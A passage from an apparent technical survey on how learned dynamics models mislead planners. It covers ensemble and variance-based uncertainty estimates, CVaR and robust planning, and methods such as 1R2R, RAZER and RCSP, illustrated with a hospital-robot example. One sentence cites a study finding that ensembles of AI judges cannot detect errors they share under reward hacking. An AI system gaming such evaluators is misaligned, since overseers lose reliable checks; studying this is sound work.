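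They compared the signals with actual rollout error on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities order the sequences, was about 0.80 for all three signals. Because the sequences came from all 200 tasks, part of this agreement may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. In a separate test, the signals identified tasks whose rollouts were no better than a frozen last frame with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. They added almost nothing there, since the amount of motion in the scene had an AUC of 0.93 on its own. They were more useful for finding tasks where the model ignored actions, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for motion.

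Hansen and Wang then tried to prevent hallucination by sampling training examples equally across tasks rather than equally across frames. With this sampling for both the tokenizer and the dynamics model, the match between predicted and real images improved by 0.88 decibels over the base model, or about 18% less squared error. Some of that gain may come from longer training. Among variants with the same extra training, rebalancing the dynamics model's data accounted for 0.46 decibels.

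They collected 50 new trajectories for each of ten tasks that the model had never seen. The model simulated candidate trajectories, and the agent carried out the one with the highest first warning signal. Retraining on these data raised the planner's score from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies or human play gave 0.362, and a random policy scored 0.118. These averages are based on only three test episodes per task.

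### What full coverage would leave

The case for coverage is strongest for perceptual hallucination. The tokenizer's reconstructions scored 38 decibels on familiar tasks but only 17 on unseen ones. An existing tokenizer trained on a far larger video collection scored 37 on the same unseen tasks without retraining.

Other results from the same study fit less well with the claim that poor coverage explains most failures. If it did, direct measures of coverage should predict them, but distance to the nearest training data had an AUC of only 0.73 for diverging scenes, and the number of training frames per task had 0.53, barely better than chance. Both measures are crude, so these results don't refute the claim. The rebalancing experiment made its gains by reweighting existing data, without adding any. And when Hansen and Wang retrained on 50 trajectories of random actions per unseen task, the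 image predictions improved by about 15 decibels, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, which may explain part of the fall.

Some errors would remain even with unlimited data from every state. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from a lack of data, from approximation error, which occurs when the type of model cannot represent the true dynamics. Many dynamics models predict a normal distribution for the next state. Suppose the robot drops 1 metre on 4% of its turns at the top step and otherwise stays level. With unlimited data, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0.04 metres and a standard deviation of 0.196 metres. Under this distribution, the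 probability of a drop of at least 0.9 metres is about 6 in a million, while the true probability is 4 in 100. The CVaR of the drop at α = 0.05 is 0.44 metres in the model and 0.8 metres in reality.

More data also cannot supply information that the sensors never record. If a wet floor looks the same as a dry one, the model can at best learn how often robots slip on floors that look like that. Unstable dynamics will still amplify any small error that remains. Gaps in data coverage are a major cause of hallucination, especially for visual models, but filling them all would not remove every missed hazard. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings extend to real robots, with sensor noise and partly hidden states.

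### Ways of estimating the error

A planner cannot compare a prediction with an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so it needs a substitute for the true error.

One measure of *ensemble disagreement* is the largest distance between any two models' mean predictions. If this distance is large, at least one model is wrong, but a small distance shows only that the models learned similar functions, which could all be wrong. The storage and the compute for training and running the ensemble grow in proportion to the number of models.

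The *largest predicted variance* is the highest variance that any member of the ensemble outputs. It requires no extra computation beyond running the ensemble. Because it reflects aleatoric uncertainty, it can flag a busy doorway even when the models have learned the randomness there accurately. The predicted variance is also a network output, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states, and it depends on the training loss. Singh examined code that trains on the squared error of a sampled prediction μ + σξ, where ξ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For a recorded value y, the expected loss is (y − μ)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0. Training therefore pushes the predicted variance towards zero however random the environment is. The code doesn't use that variance in its penalty, but a planner that did would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

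*Jensen-Rényi divergence* tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compute it from K models' predicted distributions p₁, …, p_K as

D = H(average of all the p_k) − average of all the H(p_k), with H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz.

H measures spread. If the models all predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and D is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction and D is large. This version has an exact formula for normal distributions, which avoids slow sampling. It still requires an ensemble, which Seo and colleagues train separately on top of their world model.

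A constructed example with two models shows how these measures differ. In the doorway, visitors make the robot's position hard to predict, and each model gives a standard deviation of 50 cm. At the top step, each gives 2 cm. In both places, the models' means are 10 cm apart. In the third case, both models predict the same clean turn, but the robot actually slips.

| Measure | Busy doorway | Top step, models disagree | Top step, shared mistake |
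|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between means | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 50 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Standard deviation of all predictions combined | 50.2 cm | 5.4 cm | 2 cm |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0 |

Only the divergence clearly separates the doorway from the disagreement at the step. None of the measures detects the shared mistake.

*Density estimation* might show where the model is wrong, because it measures how much training data lies near a state and action. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler, related measure, the average distance to the k nearest recorded examples. The planner has to keep the data and search them, and the result depends on how distance is defined. Pixel differences between images mean little, and distances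 between a network's internal codes can change abruptly. Tennenholtz and Mannor instead define distance as the length of the shortest path between two codes, where length is how much the decoded prediction changes along the path. This improved on ensemble penalties in control and driving tests, but it requires more computation.

Distance from the training data can also overstate or understate the model's error. A long empty corridor may be unfamiliar but easy to predict, while a point 2 cm beyond a recorded safe position may be over the edge. Checking only the predicted state can also miss errors. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the car's actions would have taken it into that area, the model predicted that it would be back at a safe spot. That predicted state looked familiar, so a check on it alone would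 not have caught the error. They therefore measure uncertainty for the starting state and action together, and set the alarm threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

*Variance across generation seeds*, the third of Hansen and Wang's signals, needs only one model but several predictions per step. Hansen and Wang treat it as epistemic uncertainty, but in a random environment even a perfect model should produce different futures from different seeds. All the samples come from the same network, so a confident mistake appears in every one.

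### When every model makes the same mistake

The effect of shared mistakes on an ensemble follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of k models has a mean squared error of σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the mean squared error of their average prediction as

(1 + ρ(k − 1)) · σ²/k.

The expected disagreement, measured as the sample variance of the predictions, is (1 − ρ)σ². For five models, the two quantities move in opposite directions.

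| Correlation ρ | Squared error of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 0 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the squared error is more than four times the estimate based on the models' disagreement. Adding models barely helps, because the squared error cannot fall below ρσ².

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ensembles of judges that score an AI system's answers. Disagreement among the judges cannot reveal an error they all share without an outside reference or extra assumptions. For a dynamics model, the outside reference is real experience, which is scarce for disasters.

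Ensemble members can share errors because they usually learn from the same data with the same architecture and loss. In the 1-metre drop example, every model with enough data would converge on the same wrong normal distribution. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, adds that ensemble disagreement does not directly compare an input with the training inputs. It detects unfamiliar inputs only if the models happen to respond differently to them.

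To save computation, developers often let ensemble members share most of one network and separate only their final layers. The four-legged robot's ensemble is built this way, and Singh notes that its five members can disagree only about information that the shared layers carry. The prediction heads in Kwon and colleagues' driving model had the same problem when they agreed with one another while an obstacle faded from the simulated future.

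### How well the estimates perform

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made an early controlled comparison of the measures then in use. They trained ensembles on recorded data from simulated robots, then tested them on data recorded by other policies and on rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model. For the rollouts, they replayed every imagined transition in the true simulator.

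The standard deviation of the combined predictions did best overall. On the half-cheetah, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 on other policies' data but only 0.61 on the exploiting policies' rollouts. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, it was 0.79 in both tests. The largest predicted variance and the largest difference between means did slightly worse. Two measures that compare the models' full probability distributions were almost uncorrelated with error on the half-cheetah.

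Lu and colleagues also found that errors often spiked suddenly, and that a rollout could recover afterwards. When they treated the largest 1% of errors as events to detect, the combined standard deviation had an AUC of 0.93. But its average precision was 0.25, so about three in four alarms were false, averaged over thresholds. The standard deviation was better at detecting large errors than states far from the data, because the models sometimes predicted distant states accurately. All these environments were deterministic, so the comparison could not test which measures separate uncertainty due to limited data from randomness in the environment.

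Benechehab and colleagues later questioned whether an ensemble is necessary. They used a single model that predicts the parts of the next state one after another, each conditional on the parts already predicted. The model can therefore learn how the parts depend on one another, as the sine and cosine of the same angle do. Policies performed better with this model's predicted variance as the uncertainty estimate than with ensembles on the same family of benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also deterministic, so any variance the model predicts must reflect its own error. In a hospital corridor, the variance would also include the unpredictability of visitors.

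Singh tested whether an ensemble's disagreement matched the ranking of its errors and whether it matched their size. For a four-legged robot, the disagreement at 100 steps had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. But only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, when about 68% would have if the disagreement had been the right size. One cause was that the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which kept their rollouts from drifting apart. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two. So the estimate was still unreliable for the largest errors, which matter most to a planner that scores only the worst outcomes. The study covers one robot walking with one gait,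 and Singh did not train a policy to test how much the wrong sizes would harm its performance.

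## Scoring plans by their worst predicted outcomes

To compare plans, a planner must reduce each plan's rollouts to a single score. The scoring rule determines how much one wrong rollout can affect the decision, and whether a run of unlikely events counts as a remote possibility or as the expected result.

### One false crash in a hundred rollouts

Suppose the hospital robot's planner simulates a harmless route 100 times. Every rollout should cost 10, but in a few of them the model wrongly predicts a crash that costs 1,000. The planner could score the route by its average cost, its worst rollout or its CVaR. It could also use a *mean-variance* score, which adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost (or subtracts it from the average reward). The table instead adds twice the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, to keep all the scores in the same units.

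| False crashes in 100 rollouts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 59.5 | 109 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 10 | 217 | 307 | 491 | 703 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 208 | 406 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst rollout | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At α = 0.05, the CVaR is the average cost of the five worst rollouts out of 100. A false crash that adds 990 to one rollout's cost raises the CVaR by 198, the average over all rollouts by 9.9, and the worst-rollout score by 990.

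In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) prefer CVaR for robots that navigate among moving obstacles. They argue that a planner that scores plans by their worst rollout may brake, hesitate or take long detours because of one extreme sample, while averaging can hide rare dangers. But once crashes fill the tail, CVaR no longer changes with the crash rate. At α = 0.05, a route that crashes in 5% of rollouts scores the same as one that crashes in half of them.

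*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives a bound on the effect of any such error. If all costs lie within a range R, and the model's estimate of the probability of exceeding any given cost is wrong by at most ε, then the model's CVaR is wrong by at most Rε/α. For one false crash, R = 990, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, so the bound is 198. A false crash therefore distorts CVaR as much as any error of its size can, and so does a missed crash of the same probability.

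The mean-variance score is about as sensitive to one false crash as CVaR is, but it also penalises unusually low costs. Suppose a route costs 60 on 90% of trips and only 10 on the rest, when a lift happens to be free. Its average cost is 55 and its standard deviation is 15, so it scores 55 + 2 × 15 = 85. A route that always costs 60 gets a better score of 60, although its cost is never lower than the first route's. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is 60 for both.

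Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, penalise the variance of the predicted states rather than of the outcomes. Their planner, a modified version of PETS, subtracts β times that variance from each plan's reward, after dividing the variance by its usual size at the same number of steps ahead. To test it, they trained an ensemble on cart-pole data from random actions, leaving out every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The planner spent less time at the missing angles than PETS did, without any explicit rule against them, but it also earned less reward. Penalising this variance can steer a robot away from a hazard that no rollout contains, provided the predictions vary there, but it will also steer the robot away from harmless places that are hard to predict.

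All these scores depend on which rollouts the planner happens to draw. If the model gives a crash a probability of 1%, then 100 rollouts contain no crash 37% of the time. Among 50 plans with that same predicted risk, each with its own rollouts, about 18 would appear perfectly safe, and the planner would choose one of them. Han and Zhu prove a bound on this sampling error. For risks between 0 and B, N rollouts and M candidate actions, every estimated CVaR is within

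(B/α) · √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of the model's exact CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ. With B = 1,000, α = 0.05, M = 50 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 152,000 rollouts to bring the bound down to 100. The bound is a worst case and typical errors are smaller, but the number of rollouts it requires grows with 1/α². As Han and Zhu point out, the guarantee concerns only the model's own predictions, and a plan that is safe in a wrong model may still be unsafe in reality.

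### Whole trips or single steps

The scores in the table apply once, to the total cost of a trip. A planner can instead apply CVaR at every step, working backwards from the end. For a trip with five costs, c₁ to c₅, the two versions are

whole trip: CVaR_α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅)

every step: CVaR_α(c₁ + CVaR_α(c₂ + CVaR_α(c₃ + CVaR_α(c₄ + CVaR_α(c₅))))),

where each inner CVaR starts from the state that the robot has reached by then. Researchers call the whole-trip version *static* risk and the stepwise version *dynamic* or *nested* risk.

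Whole-trip and stepwise CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose the robot passes five doorways, and at each one a visitor steps out with probability 0.1 and delays the robot by 10 minutes. The average total delay is 5 minutes. At α = 0.1, the whole-trip CVaR is 19 minutes. The stepwise CVaR is 50 minutes, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each doorway all include a visitor. The planner therefore scores the trip as if all five visitors were certain to appear, although the probability of that under the model is 1 in 100,000.

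The gap arises because the two measures reweight probabilities differently. Whole-trip CVaR can multiply a path's probability by at most 1/α, which is 10 here, while stepwise CVaR can multiply it by 10 at each step, or 100,000 over five steps. A path whose probability can be multiplied that much is rare, so there is little data to check predictions about it. A hospital that recorded 50 trips a day would see five visitors in a row about once every five and a half years. If the doorways are independent, recordings of single doorways are enough to check the model. In general, though, each bad step puts the robot in a less familiar state, so the model has fewer examples for predicting the next step.

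*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) nevertheless uses stepwise risk for planning with a learned model. The best action then depends only on the current state, so standard reinforcement learning methods still work. Under whole-trip CVaR, it also depends on how the trip has gone so far. After a quick start, for example, a trip may no longer be able to finish among the worst 10%, so its remaining risks stop affecting the score. Stepwise risk also penalises a policy for leaving the region covered by the data at any step, and it doesn't need full-length rollouts, over which model errors accumulate. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that stepwise risk can be too cautious and is hard to interpret or to set at the right level.

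No general rule converts one kind of α into the other. Limiting the total multiplication over five steps to 10 requires a stepwise α of 0.63, but the stepwise score for the doorways is then 7.9 minutes, well below the whole-trip score of 19 minutes. A mild setting can become severe on a long trip, since α = 0.9 allows a factor of 194 over 50 steps.

Researchers therefore sometimes optimise stepwise risk and report whole-trip risk. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible actions and outcomes. Such a search usually stores only an average return for each action, so it cannot distinguish an action that always returns 5 from one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Trinh and colleagues' planners store a distribution of returns for each action and choose by its CVaR. On stochastic test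 problems, they achieved better whole-trip CVaR than searches that maximise the average. No competing search was risk-averse, so the comparison doesn't show how much the planners lost by optimising the stepwise score. The planners also used a given model, and Trinh and colleagues leave learned dynamics to future work.

Pariente and Indelman instead apply CVaR to the robot's uncertainty about its current state. A robot that can't tell exactly how close it is to the top step keeps a probability distribution over its possible positions. Their planner averages an action's cost over the worst 10% of those positions, then adds the ordinary expected future costs. Their error bound includes the factor 1/α only once. For stepwise CVaR, the corresponding bound on estimation error grows as 1/α raised to the number of steps, which again gives 100,000 for five steps at α = 0.1.

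This stability comes with narrower protection. If the robot always knows its state, and the state and action determine the immediate cost, the score equals the expected cost, which would be 5 minutes for the doorway delay. Pariente and Indelman also warn that the score can underestimate the risk of a whole trip when costs at different steps are strongly correlated.

Their experiments, which used given models, show that the effect of caution on reaching the goal depends on the task. In a pursuit game, two danger zones had an average reward of zero but a 10% chance of a large loss. With one of the two planners tested, the new score reduced the time in those zones from 4.03 steps per episode to 0.04, and the robot still always reached its goal. In another task, the robot had to push an object close to an obstacle. With the same planner, the new score reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per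 episode, but it also reduced the share of episodes that reached the goal from 64% to 33%.

### 1R2R: training on the worst successors

Rigter and colleagues built stepwise risk into 1R2R, an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning. It trains seven dynamics models on the fixed dataset and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best. Each model outputs a normal distribution for the next state and reward. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

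1. Pick a recorded state and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw ten possible next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank them by the learned value function's estimate of future reward.
4. Keep the worst fraction α and discard the rest. At α = 0.5, this keeps five states.
5. Choose one of the remaining states at random and add the transition to the simulated data.
6. Continue from that state until the rollout is one or five steps long, depending on the task.
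7. Update the policy and the value function on equal shares of real and simulated data.

The simulated data therefore contain only the worse outcomes of each action. This lowers an action's estimated value most when its predicted outcomes vary widely, whether because the environment is random or because the models disagree. 1R2R mixes the predictions of all five models and takes the worst outcomes of the mixture, whereas some methods search for the single most damaging model.

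For normal distributions, the size of the penalty has an exact formula. Let σ_A be the standard deviation that each model predicts, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and let σ_E be the standard deviation of the models' means, which represents epistemic uncertainty. If the value changes by K for each unit of change in the next state, then

CVaR_α = V(μ₀) − |K| · √(σ_E² + σ_A²) · exp(−z²/2) / (α√(2π)).

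Here V(μ₀) is the value at the centre of the predictions, and z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1, z is −1.28 and the final factor is about 1.755. With K = 1, σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 3, the square root is 5 and the penalty is 8.8.

Because the two uncertainties combine under a square root, disagreement among the models adds less to the penalty where the environment is noisy. Where the environment has no randomness, σ_E = 3 produces a penalty of 5.3. Where σ_A = 4, the noise alone produces a penalty of 7.0, and the same disagreement adds only 1.8. A policy trained this way has less reason to avoid an unfamiliar place if that place is also noisy.

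Rigter and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a single-step problem. A policy that maximises the average chooses an action outside the data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the best action lies inside the data and gives steadier results than an alternative with a higher average.

The method also misses hazards that its models cannot represent. A normal distribution almost never produces the rare 1-metre drop at the top step, so the ten candidates will seldom include it. Rigter and colleagues note that their implementation does not suit environments where an action can have several distinct outcomes.

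### A wrong value function selects the wrong tail

Even when the models predict a disaster, 1R2R guards against it only if the value function gives it a low value. Suppose that nine of the ten candidate states leave the robot in the corridor and one puts it at the bottom of the stairs. The dataset contains no falls, so the value function has not been trained on any example of a fallen robot being stuck. It may rate the bottom of the stairs highly because that spot is close to the ward. At α = 0.5, the algorithm then discards the fall as one of the five best outcomes.

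Ordinary training would have included the fall in about one in ten simulated transitions. Here the risk-averse step removes it entirely, so training misses a hazard that the model predicted. If the value function instead rates a harmless state too low, the result is a false alarm, and 1R2R selects that state up to twice as often as the model predicts.

Real data limit this damage, because the algorithm does not filter recorded transitions by value. When Rigter and colleagues trained only on model-generated data, the CVaR fell on all six datasets they tested, in one case from 46.0 to 1.8. The datasets came from a simulated walking robot subject to random pushes. Using a larger ensemble, or drawing 50 candidate states instead of ten, gave similar or slightly worse results in most cases.

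### What risk aversion bought, and what it cost

The clearest test of 1R2R is a currency task. The agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, while the exchange rate varies randomly. Waiting may bring a better rate, but it may also force the agent to sell at a bad one. The table shows CVaR for whole episodes at α = 0.1, and higher scores are better. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that does not use a dynamics model.

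| Method | CVaR | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 |
| 1R2R with one model instead of an ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 |

Risk aversion doubled the return in the worst episodes and reduced the average return by about a fifth. Most of the benefit remained with a single model, where no disagreement between models could reveal gaps in the data. The gain on this task therefore came mainly from caution about exchange rates.

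The ensemble and the risk-averse sampling mattered more for stable training on the robot tasks. Without risk aversion, the value function diverged on three of the 12 datasets from robots subject to random pushes, in at least one of the five training runs on each. It also diverged on several datasets from robots without pushes, where the only risk to avoid was the model's error. Training with a single model diverged on some of these datasets too.

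1R2R's weakest results were on the Medium-Expert datasets, which mix trajectories from a mediocre policy and an expert. On the walking robot with strong pushes, it had a CVaR of 10.8. TD3+BC, a risk-neutral method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and uses no dynamics model, reached 60.2. Rigter and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that model-based methods do worse on data from several distinct kinds of behaviour.

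The settings behind these scores also show that stepwise and whole-episode risk correspond only loosely. Rigter and colleagues judged 1R2R by whole-episode CVaR at α = 0.1, but they trained it with stepwise levels between 0.5 and 0.9. They chose the stepwise level and rollout length for each dataset by trying policies in the test environment. A hospital with only a fixed dataset could not tune the algorithm this way, so its results might be worse.

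### Penalising noise without waiting for a crash

1R2R treats randomness and lack of data alike. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, separate them in RAZER, a planner that extends PETS and searches while the robot moves. RAZER scores each plan by

expected cost + w_A · Σ (predicted noise at each step) − w_E · Σ (disagreement at each step).

The predicted noise is the square root of the average variance that the ensemble's models output. The disagreement is the spread among the models' predictions, and subtracting it acts as an exploration bonus. The weights w_A and w_E set the strength of the two terms.

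The main test by Vlastelica and colleagues is a maze in which an agent must cross one of three bridges over lava. The longest route has walls, a shorter one has no walls, and the shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind. They first collected data with the exploration bonus so that the data covered all parts of the maze. They then ran RAZER and a planner that minimises expected cost with the same learned model. The expected-cost planner succeeded in 58% of runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge and fell. RAZER succeeded in up to 96%, depending on the size of the noise penalty. With a very large penalty, the agent became so cautious that it moved only slowly.

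The sampling problem explains much of the difference. When every sampled crossing succeeds, neither the average cost nor the CVaR of the samples reflects the danger. RAZER can still penalise the windy bridge because each model outputs its predicted variance directly.

This advantage depends on the data. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that, with too little data, the agent may avoid harmless places where it overestimates the uncertainty, or enter unsafe ones where it underestimates it. The bridge experiment used a model with good coverage. It shows that averaging over predicted outcomes can lead to bad plans even with a good model, but it gives little evidence of how RAZER would behave with a poor one.

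Caution does not always reduce average performance. In another test, Vlastelica and colleagues added noise to the half-cheetah's actions whenever it ran above a certain speed, and trained the models from scratch. The planner without a noise penalty sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than RAZER. In a third test, a robot arm whose grip was unreliable in some places slid a box across the table and lifted it only where the grip was reliable. That planner used copies of the true simulator instead of learned models, so the result is evidence only about the score.

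### Where the safety came from in RCSP

An experiment by Han and Zhu separates the effect of a risk score from that of a safety filter. Their planner, RCSP, predicts the motion of nearby obstacles with a small family of models instead of a neural network. The models cover obstacles that stand still, move at various speeds, give way or behave aggressively. RCSP updates the probability of each model as it observes the obstacles but keeps every probability above zero, so it can still plan for an aggressive obstacle after a long quiet period. It cannot predict motion that none of the models produces.

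At each step, RCSP samples possible futures from these models and simulates each candidate velocity in all of them. It scores each velocity by its average progress towards the goal minus a multiple of the CVaR of the risk, where the risk rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. The safety filter then checks the chosen velocity with its own short prediction and can replace it if the robot would come too close.

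Han and Zhu tested several versions in 60 simulated runs through passages that moving obstacles could close.

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR and filter | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average risk and filter | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CVaR without filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |

With average risk in place of CVaR, the robot failed to arrive in one more run out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the filter led to 49 more failures. Most of the safety in this experiment therefore came from the filter, and the choice of risk score made little difference to whether the robot arrived. CVaR did slightly reduce a combined measure of slow movement and closeness to obstacles.

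A filter alone was probably not enough in these passages. A controller with a related safety constraint, but without RCSP's sampled futures, reached the goal in only two of the 60 runs. It also differed from RCSP in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the sampled futures contributed.

Han and Zhu also found that the filter worked without risk-averse planning. Adding it to a standard navigation system raised the success rate from 53% to 97% over 30 runs. In a simpler task where the robot could observe more of its surroundings, the filter had identical results with and without CVaR, with 95% success in 20 episodes. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for navigation among moving obstacles, the full version of RCSP reached the goal in 80% of runs, compared with 97% and 93% for two established planners.

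## Planning against the worst model that fits the data

1R2R pools its five dynamics models and takes the worst outcomes of the mixture. A planner can instead keep the models separate and judge each plan by whichever model is worst for it. If 𝓜 is the set of models that fit the data, and J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in model M, the planner solves

maximise over π: the minimum over M in 𝓜 of J_M(π).

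This *max-min* objective scores a policy by its average return under the worst model in the set. It therefore takes full account of epistemic uncertainty (not knowing which model is right) but is indifferent to aleatoric uncertainty (the randomness within each model). Rigter considers this indifference natural for a policy that will run many times in the same environment, where good and bad luck average out. The planner also needs only the set of models, not a probability for each one.

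### Robust Markov decision processes

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed this idea for Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are known only approximately. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. The planner works backwards from the end, as it would in an ordinary process, but an imagined opponent picks the worst member of each set:

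V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The recursion works because the opponent chooses independently at every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. Rectangularity also makes the planner very cautious. In the five-doorway example, each doorway has an estimated 0.1 probability of a ten-minute delay, so the estimated average total delay is 5 minutes. If the true probability at any doorway could be as high as 0.2, a rectangular opponent raises all five probabilities and brings the average to 10 minutes, whereas an opponent who may alter only one doorway brings it to 6.

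Chow and colleagues point out that rectangular sets correspond to stepwise risk measures, which explains why stepwise CVaR is so severe. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect an efficient method that works in every case. Limiting the number of errors in a run can make the problem tractable again.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raise the more basic objection that robust planning of this kind assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities at every state. To get it, an agent would have to explore everywhere and observe every failure the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

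### How much model error CVaR covers

Whole-trip CVaR corresponds to a more limited opponent, the one with a single budget of 1/α for the whole run. Chow and colleagues proved this equivalence for runs of a fixed, finite length, with the condition that the altered probabilities at each step still sum to one.

If the real environment lies within these limits, the model's CVaR is an upper bound on the true average cost. But small errors compound quickly over many steps. If every transition in a 50-step run is 5% more likely in reality than in the model, the whole run is 1.05^50, or about 11.5, times as likely. Planning at α = 0.2 covers only a factor of 5, so covering this run would require an α below 0.087.

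The bound also applies to the true average, while cautious planning is usually concerned with the true CVaR. To cover the worst 5% of real outcomes when run probabilities may be wrong by a factor of five, the planner must use α = 0.05/5 = 0.01. A single α then has to account for both chance and model error, and at 0.01 the sampling bound from RCSP requires 25 times as many rollouts as at 0.05.

Computing the best policy for this objective is harder than researchers had thought. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state, and many later planners adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this algorithm can return the wrong policy, however finely it divides the risk levels.

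In a constructed example of the error, the robot starts in the west wing or the east wing with equal probability. From the west wing, the trip always takes 10 minutes. From the east wing, the robot can use a ramp, which takes 14 minutes, or a lift, which takes 4 or 20 minutes with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 14 minutes with the ramp and 15 with the lift, so the ramp is better. The algorithm's equations give 13.2 minutes, which no policy can achieve. In these equations, the opponent must choose a weight for each wing before the robot picks its route. The opponent does best by putting 80% of the weight on the east wing. The ramp and the lift then score the same, so the algorithm may return the lift.

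The mistake makes a method meant to be cautious too optimistic. The equivalence still holds, because it concerns the cost of one fixed policy, and algorithms that track the cost so far instead of the risk level also remain valid. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) constructed a decision process in which no single policy of this type is optimal at every starting α. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk.

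### How large the set should be

Suppose the robot has made 50 trips past the stairs and 1,000 trips by a detour, all without a crash. A safe trip costs 10 past the stairs and 60 by the detour, and a trip with a crash costs 1,000 in total. The estimated crash rate is zero on both routes. A robust planner also considers every higher rate that the safe trips fail to rule out. After n safe trips, the highest such rate at confidence level 1 − δ is

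1 − δ^(1/n),

because a route with that crash rate would produce n safe trips in a row with probability δ.

| Confidence | Highest crash rate by the stairs | Worst-case cost, stairs | Worst-case cost, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 23.6 | 60.7 | stairs |
| 80% | 3.2% | 41.4 | 61.5 | stairs |
| 95% | 5.8% | 67.6 | 62.8 | detour |
| 99% | 8.8% | 97.1 | 64.3 | detour |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

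If the true crash rate by the stairs is 8%, a trip there has an average cost of 89, and the robot should take the detour. The 80% confidence set contains no crash rate high enough to make it do so. The 95% set also excludes the true rate, but it includes one high enough that the robot chooses the detour. If the stairs are harmless, though, that choice adds 50 to the cost of every trip. Five more safe trips past the stairs would reverse the choice, but a robot that takes the detour never makes them. At 100% confidence, the data rule out no models, so every action looks disastrous and the planner has no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

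One less pessimistic method is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the same model. At 99% confidence, the stairs can cost up to 37 more than the detour, and the detour up to 54 more than the stairs. Minimax regret therefore chooses the stairs, whereas max-min chooses the detour. Other methods apply the worst case only to safety costs or, like the Bayesian method NEUBAY, average over the plausible models.

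The table includes a crash because whoever built the set already knew that crashes were possible. A learned ensemble may not include one, because it contains a crash only if at least one of its members predicts it.

### RAMBO: training the model to be an opponent

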